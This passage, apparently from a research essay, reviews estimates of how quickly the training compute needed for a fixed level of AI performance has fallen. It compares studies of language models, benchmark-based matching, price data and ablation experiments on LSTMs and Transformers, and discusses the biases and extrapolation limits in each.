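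It is unclear how much further the requirement could fall at AlexNet's level. Most of the 44-fold gain came from making fewer passes through the training photographs, and EfficientNet already needs only four. If the requirement had kept halving every 16 months from May 2019 to the end of 2026, it would have fallen by another factor of about 50, to about 1.2 × 10^14 operations. To reach that total with one full pass, a network could use only about 30 million operations per guess, less than a quarter of what the ShuffleNets use. A program could also learn from a fraction of the photographs. Neither approach is obviously impossible, but no published run appears to have come close to that total.

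*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a rough estimate of the minimum training compute for a much harder target. ViT-Huge/14, a large vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 89 per cent, took 4 × 10^21 operations to train, and the estimate is that a ten-billionth of that, 4 × 10^11, could have been enough. Training EfficientNet-b0 on 340 photographs takes about as many operations. The estimate relies on a theorem about how many parameters a network needs to fit its data smoothly. The theorem's formula is based on the number of training examples, but the estimate uses the number of categories, 1,000, instead. With 1.28 million photographs, the number of parameters would be over a thousand times as large.

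## Statistics from published language models

Training a leading language model costs many millions of dollars, so researchers can't retrain a series of them as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers. Most estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls come from statistics on models that others have trained. For each model, a researcher needs the training compute, a measure of performance and the release date.

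One method, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for ImageNet, fits a formula to compute, data and date, and attributes to better software whatever compute and data can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure technical progress in much the same way. The estimate's accuracy depends on the formula, which usually assumes that software improves at a steady rate and helps small and large models equally.

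The other method is to pick a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less compute. This tracks the best-known requirement B(t) more directly and needs almost no theory. But each trend line runs through only a few models, so one wrong compute figure can change the answer greatly. The method also assumes that two models with the same score are equally good.

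### An eight-month halving time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the first method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. The test texts came from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. In simplified notation, the formula is

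loss = a / (N e^(gt))^α + b / (D e^(ht))^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and t is the date in years. The fit supplies the other quantities. At a fixed date this is a scaling law, a rule for how loss falls as models and their training texts grow. The exponentials make every parameter and every token worth more each year. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

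Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3. They compared about 90 variants of their formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best variants together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

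Ho and colleagues extrapolated that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Their estimate that compute requirements halve every 8.4 months gives a gain of only about 7,400-fold over those nine years, and the two ends of its interval give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also warned that recent methods might do little for small models, and later experiments supported this.

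The interval has since widened. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues gave 2 to 22 months at 90 per cent confidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho of all such estimates, reports a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year after a recalculation on updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, which is equivalent to the original interval.

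### Whitfill's objection

This formula makes software quality depend only on the date, so it treats all laboratories' software as equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that laboratories differ, and that they probably decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A laboratory with excellent algorithms may release the best model without a huge dataset, while one with poor algorithms uses more data to keep up. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also gather the most data, the error goes in the opposite direction.

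Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and dates. With true progress of 45 per cent a year, the estimated rate was 93 per cent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5 per cent when it was 0.5. These estimates depend on the assumed amount of variation between laboratories.

Some evidence suggests that the error overstates progress. The exponent β measures how quickly loss falls as training data grows. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill's first-pass guess was that they had overstated it about ninefold. If so, a halving time of eight months would become more than six years.

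The ninefold figure is probably too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues attributed their low β to the scale of the models in their data. Their formula also omits a constant, included in the experimental formula, for the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Without that constant, the whole fitted loss has to shrink slowly towards zero, which requires a small β whether or not laboratories differ. Ho and colleagues report that the omission makes no practical difference to the halving time. Even so, Ho conceded the main point in the Epoch AI review, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

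Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. They fitted a formula to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and gave each major developer its own level of efficiency. Progress shared by all developers came to a factor of 7.5 between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the shared progress is roughly 3.5 times a year, close to the original 3. This resolves only part of the objection, because efficiency also varied among models from the same developer, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

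### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia is a long way from what people want language models to do. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, are closer, but the best models usually master one within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

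score = σ(s × (C − d)).

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ImageNet formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute by

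C = k ln(compute) + q,

where q is the quality of the software. To estimate k separately, they used families of models that one company had trained by the same recipe at several sizes. This avoids much of Whitfill's problem, because the software hardly varies within a family. Unfortunately only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

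Small differences in k have a large effect on the estimated yearly factor. The first two Llama families gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which correspond to yearly factors of 5 and 4. Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20, and Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1, which means no progress, to 50. When they estimated k from all the models together, the factor for the most capable models fell to 2.7. A regression that fitted compute and date at the same time gave a factor of 20.

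They also matched models directly, within narrow bands of capability, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Matching is especially unreliable over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, the annual factor would be 5^12, or about 240 million.

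### Scher's estimate of 60 times a year

Aaron Scher used only matching in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and performance from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

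| Index score | Record-holders | Yearly fall in compute (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |

Scores of 50, 55 and 60 had only two record-holders each, and gave factors of 2, 11 and 6. Scher averaged the logarithms of the factors, weighting each by a personal judgement of its reliability and giving those three no weight. The result was 57 times a year, which the title rounds to 60. The median of all twelve factors is 16. Much of the difference between the average and the median comes from the line for a score of 45, which covers less than seven months. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25.

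A critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 caused the high figures, because their makers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable. Scher replied that even most of the low results were above 3 times a year, the rate Scher had previously believed. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the lines.

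Scher, who also took other studies into account, expected compute requirements to fall 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training. Scher expected some model to reach 65 within a year with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, and the critic expected about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. They disagreed much more about the method than about the answer. Scher also expected the index to change its benchmarks over time, which would make either prediction hard to score.

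### Missing compute, extra reasoning and borrowed ability

Developers often don't publish the training compute of closed models, whose parameters are private. Scher's data has no compute figure for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in it to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20. The lines for the lowest scores therefore start from a model much better than those scores required. OpenAI's o1 is missing too, and it may well have reached Grok 3's level earlier with less compute. Both gaps make the fall in compute look too steep, whereas missing a recent, efficient model would make it look too shallow. A couple of errors in the database also led early versions of the analysis to give rates as high as 200 times a year.

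Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their scores without more training. Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with an eleventh of the training compute, but it produced about seven times as many tokens on the index. Scher estimated that it cost $38 to run, against $3.40 for the older model. Scher considers such costs too small to matter for most purposes, but they matter a lot for a threshold in running compute, such as any of Moravec's.

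Newer models may also have been trained on material that resembles the benchmarks. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks on which the large developers report results with those on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first kind. That is less than three months of progress at the frontier, and random splits of the benchmarks fairly often gave a difference as large. But with k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a twofold difference in training compute, so a bias too small to detect this way could still badly distort a comparison between two models released a few months apart.

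Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the counting of training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute that trained BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist. Scher saw no reason to exclude distilled models, since later developers do have larger models to learn from. Including them changed the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* only from 6 to 5 times a year. However, companies often don't reveal whether they used distillation, so nobody can cleanly separate distilled models from the rest.

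### Better data counted as better algorithms

If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found that hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Newer models may be more efficient partly because they learn from better text. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Ho largely agreed in the Epoch AI review. The 2024 formula could not have separated this effect from better algorithms, because both make a token more valuable.

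In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch, combining training recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and text together gained a factor of only about 15 over the oldest pair in six years, or 1.57 a year, compared with the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate factors.

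A gain of 1.57 times a year means a halving time of about 18 months, more than twice the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han think their small models missed techniques that help only at large scale, so their figure may be too low for leading models. The share due to data may be too high, because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks were English multiple-choice questions.

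It makes little difference to a compute threshold whether better text or better algorithms lowered the requirement, as long as later developers can get the text. The distinction matters more for how long the requirement can keep falling, because most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same copy of the web, and developers can improve a selection only so far.

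### How far apart the estimates are

In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess was that compute requirements fall by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, for which there are hardly any public compute figures. Ho admitted that the guess might have been different on another day. As a check, the review compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same training compute but scores much worse on a general knowledge test. That comparison suggests a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

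| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute (factor) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64, after updating |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5 | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, direct matching | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone*, regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
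| Scher, own expectation | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI review, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals, the range for direct matching is the spread between bands of capability, and the last two are personal judgements. The estimates aren't independent either, since several use the same database and Ho took part in three of the studies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that sources still disagreed about the rate by an order of magnitude. In Tadepalli's model of automated AI research, the rate was the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate by itself.

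### Running compute, inferred from prices

Developers say even less about the compute their models use to answer questions, but they do publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. This allows for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but use many tokens. The prices covered April 2024 to October 2025, and the largest sample was for GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted

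ln(price) = c₀ + c₁ ln(p / (1 − p)) + c₂t,

where p is the share of correct answers and t is the date. The coefficient c₂ gives the yearly change in price for the same performance. Their main sample left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

Estimating the fall in compute from the fall in price took two further steps. The first was to look only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any company with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. For GPQA-Diamond, that price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. The second step was to allow for cheaper hardware, whose cost for the same performance falls by about 30 per cent a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 gives a yearly fall in compute by a factor of 3.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.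 For a set of competition mathematics problems, the factor was 3.3.

The result depends heavily on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues used all 72 price records for open-weight models instead of the 35 in the main sample, the GPQA-Diamond factor became 0.85, which would mean a slight rise in the cost of the same performance. The interval, 0.43 to 1.70, includes 1, which would mean no change. They argue that customers mostly want the cheapest model that is good enough, while developers of the excluded models may be aiming for speed or other abilities. That is a good reason to use the restricted sample to estimate B(t), but the restriction also makes a decline more likely to appear, because every model in the sample must be either cheaper or better than each earlier one.

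Prices can change for reasons unrelated to compute. Closed models that scored between 40 and 60 per cent suddenly became much cheaper while comparable open models did not, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition was the cause. A provider can also cut its price without changing the number of operations per answer, by accepting slower responses or keeping its machines busier. The hardware adjustment is an average and may not match what a particular provider pays. The rate of decline also varied widely with model quality. With closed models included and before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest.

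*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three halving times agree closely: 8 months from Ho and colleagues; 6 months from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed a fourfold improvement a year; and 7½ months from Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho's figure is for the compute needed to train a text predictor and Gundlach's is for the price of answering exam questions, and there is no particular reason for the two to fall at the same rate.

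### Catching up and advancing

Scher distinguishes catching up from advancing. The rate of catching up is how fast the compute requirement falls for a score that a model has already reached. The rate of advancing is how fast better software raises the highest score anyone can reach. Catching up is easier to measure because developers train models with less compute to match old scores, but they hardly ever scale up old methods to reach new ones, as with the programs before AlexNet.

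Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least compute used to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The best model of the last period, however, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first. By their formula, compute accounted for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later model's, and the growth in compute alone could explain the whole improvement.

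Developers who catch up have several advantages over the first to reach a score. The first model may have used far more compute than it needed, as Grok 4 apparently did. Later developers know that the result is possible and can copy the methods behind it. They can also train on a stronger model's output, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists among the main ways for laboratories with little compute to compete. This technique, called distillation, can reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distil. Smaller training runs also cost less, so a team can afford more experiments.

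Catch-up progress isn't necessarily faster than progress at the frontier. Scher notes that extra compute may help less and less at the frontier. If so, a better algorithm could replace a very large amount of compute there, as the ImageNet formula implied for the hardest targets.

Even catching up may be slow for some tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of compute for pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used about 7,000 models and saved versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier generations still fitted later ones, with less than 2 per cent error in the share of models expected to fall below them. If the best score for a given amount of compute has hardly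 risen, the compute needed for a given score can't have fallen much. In mathematical reasoning, however, the limit kept rising from one generation to the next.

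## Controlled tests of where language-model gains come from

Each new published model differs from earlier ones in design, training text and size at once, so statistics on these models can't show which changes lowered the compute requirement. An experimenter can separate the effects of these changes by training many small models that differ in one respect. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces one component of a modern model with its older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well as before.

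Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. In small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They think most of the rest comes from a few changes that help large models far more than small ones.

### The gain as a function of compute

Most earlier studies treated the compute-equivalent gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with

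C / f(C).

If f(C) is 2 for every C, the new method halves the compute needed at every level of performance, and a test at any one size is enough to measure the gain. If f(C) grows with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a test on small models understates the gain for large ones. Christiano's two chess matches would measure the same kind of function at two points. If no amount of compute would bring the old method to a given level of performance, as with AlexNet at 85 per cent, f(C) is undefined there.

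A University of Chicago team had already suspected that the gains depend on scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, they reported, based on a literature review and some small tests, that the largest historical advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

### One change at a time

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text. They set the target loss at 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. That is a very poor loss, equivalent to choosing the next token from about 200 equally likely ones.

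| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adjusting parameters with AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Marking the positions of tokens by the rotary method instead of the original one | 1.44 |
| Using SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler kind of normalisation, RMSNorm | 1.09 |
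| Choosing the best of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Each change improves efficiency by a factor of less than 2, and the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but in their tests it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

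They found the same shortfall when they started from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

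They explain that the parts of a model are suited to one another. An old part can do worse in a modern model than in the model it was first used in, so an ablation makes its replacement look more valuable than it was. The size of this effect is uncertain. Lines fitted through runs of many sizes give the combined figures of 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not far below 3.55. By either method, the tested changes to the Transformer since 2017 reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 3 at this scale.

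### LSTMs against Transformers

To find out whether the gains grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers, Retro Transformers and LSTMs at a dozen or more sizes each. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. To improve the LSTMs, they turned off dropout, a safeguard against memorising a small training set; in one test, this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than single-layer ones.

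They fitted the best results for each design with the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needs 7.9 times the compute of the modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor of 1.9, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above the floor. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the gap widens because the Transformer's compute grows only as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067 / 0.093 = 0.72. The Transformer can match the improvement from a tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute with a 5.2-fold (10^0.72) increase in its own, so the gain in compute efficiency grows by a factor of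 1.9.

Even the figure of 29 involves some extrapolation. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations, but the fitted line reaches 2.5 above the floor only at about 8 × 10^17.

The two Transformers have such similar exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, that Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes since 2017 as equally useful at every size. Taken at face value, though, the small difference would double the modern Transformer's advantage as compute grows from 10^15 to 10^22 operations.

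The second scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a tenfold increase in compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, named after a DeepMind model, increases both about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a published formula for loss, without training any models. They estimate that the two rules are almost equally good at 10^19 operations, and that the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule the developers of many models followed.

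For a notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the whole reconstruction is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

or 3,360 before rounding. The 352 is the gain from the LSTM to a Transformer under the old rule, and the 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla rule. The 2.6 combines the ablated changes with a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes make up log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360), or 88 per cent, of the total, and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers makes up 72 per cent on its own. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained.

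### Growth that depends on the reference method

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. In its hypothetical example, researchers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and discover nothing more, but keep training larger models. Each year's models beat an LSTM by a wider margin than the previous year's, so a study that compared them with LSTMs would report steady algorithmic progress. One commenter doubted the argument because models released in the same year vary in size, so statistics should in principle be able to separate the effect of size from that of release date. The commenter conceded that date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

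Gundlach and colleagues give a starker example. They imagine a series of models, all modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts, whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. A dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, needs twice the compute to match any model in the series, so the gain over it stays at 2 and its growth rate is zero. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, even though the method never changes, because the LSTM's compute would have to grow 6.7-fold a year (4.1 × 1.63) to match the series. An LSTM that needed 1,000 times as much compute as the first year's model would need 1,630 times as much as the second year's and about 2,660 times as much as the third's.

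The factor of 2 is probably too simple. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. With gains like these, the growth rate against a dense Transformer would be above zero, but it would still depend on the older method used for comparison.

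In the imaginary series, the lowest known compute requirement for any fixed level of performance doesn't fall after the first year. The 63 per cent figure arises because each year's comparison is made at a higher level of performance than the last. Using it to correct a fixed task's compute threshold for better software would lower the threshold every year without justification.

### The requirement at small budgets

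For a fixed task, the relevant efficiency gain is the one at that task's level of performance. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade. Hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves 32-fold over the same time. If the compute requirement falls 20-fold in ten years, it halves every 28 months, compared with about every 11 months for a 3,360-fold fall from 2012 to 2023.

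The larger figure is also measured against an LSTM that nobody ever trained. By the fitted lines, an LSTM would have needed more than 10^25 operations to match a Transformer of 2023, far more than any training run used in the years when LSTMs were the best method. Gains over image classifiers from before AlexNet are likewise measured against programs that nobody could have run at the required scale.

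The comparison with hardware holds only if gains from better text are excluded, and for a compute threshold they should count. Gundlach and colleagues also multiply their 7.9-fold gain for tiny models by rough estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76, more than twice the hardware improvement. The factor for better text in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* was well above 3.

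The rapid gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, seem compatible with the slow rate. Contestants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a set loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that they had made training 31 times as fast between May 2024 and March 2026. But they set most of the first twenty records with methods imported or adapted from research elsewhere. Over the whole period, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and new inventions only 1.6. The contest also measures time rather than operations, so a software update can count as a gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that installing a newer version of PyTorch once cut the time by 9 per cent.

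The same problem affects a figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which credits algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss. Costs are no easier to interpret. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better text. Only the better learning algorithms and better text would clearly lower the number of operations, together by a factor of 40. But the factors are a guess, chosen to multiply to the known total, so they show only that modest progress in algorithms is compatible with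 a very large fall in cost.

### How much the extrapolation can bear

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their total is by raising and lowering the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient A fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first method is more reasonable, because the second also changes the predicted losses at sizes they had tested. Even so, the first method gives a 70-fold range, which includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

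Revising the experiments also changed the total, from 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the 2026 ICML conference to 3,360 in the latest version of the paper. The share due to scale-dependent changes fell only from 89 to 88 per cent. The share therefore looks much more reliable than the total, although both assume that the fitted lines stay straight.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho found the argument for scale dependence fairly persuasive but objected to "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, because its largest run took about 10^17 operations and the comparison with 2023 requires estimating its loss at more than 10^25. If the LSTM line bent even slightly in either direction over those eight orders of magnitude, the total could change greatly. Ho said the experiments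 were small because compute was short. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors.

The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the Transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They took most of their settings from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets. One of these settings let the training signal reach back only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could use all 128 in each passage. Better settings might have narrowed the gap or changed the slope. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

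Other experiments give mixed support for Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers and LSTMs. Droppo and Elibol also found, in 2021, that loss falls faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech. But several other studies found that changing a model's design or training method hardly affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer exponent of 0.093 lies within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an earlier study that used the same tokenizer, so the Transformer half of their comparison looks sound.

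Nobody appears to have repeated the LSTM runs at a larger scale. The closest independent test is by Patel and Han, who found a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that gains since the Transformer are less than 10-fold in small models. But Patel and Han did not test an LSTM, and they leave larger runs to future work.

The experiments also leave out many possible sources of improvement. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* complained that the ablations covered only six of more than forty innovations, and estimated that one of those missing, an optimiser called Muon, gives about a twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that Muon and many of the others came after 2023, the end of the period they were trying to explain. Reasoning models, which also came later, may improve performance as much as a tenfold increase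 in training compute would, but they take much more compute to run. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before his review although training compute grew little. Methods whose gains depend on scale can't easily explain that, and he thinks better data is the likelier cause.

### Whether small budgets had to improve slowly

Forethought used figures from the first version of the paper to separate the effects of growing compute and new methods. Between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress at that budget would have been much slower after the switch. Forethought infers that a legal cap on the size of training runs would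 stay effective for longer than would be expected if the compute requirement fell threefold each year.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of this dependence. Economists usually assume that capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so that doubling A always doubles capability. The alternative is

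capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 1,000, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 10,000 to 100,000. But once A reaches 1,000, better algorithms have no effect until compute grows as well. The appendix says Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong. That is too strong for a result based on models of under 30 million parameters, but a gain that rises from 7.9 to 29 as the target gets harder is hard to reconcile with A × T.

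The same appendix gives another reason why progress has favoured large models. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had much more reason to look for methods that would work well at the next size up than for methods that made the most of a small amount of compute. If compute had stopped growing, they might have worked on small training runs, as some academic laboratories do now. Christiano had the same worry about chess programmers. If this explanation is right, the requirement at 10^16 operations fell only 20-fold partly because few people were trying to lower it, and the slow decline is weak evidence about how low it could go.

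## Forecasts that let the requirement fall over time

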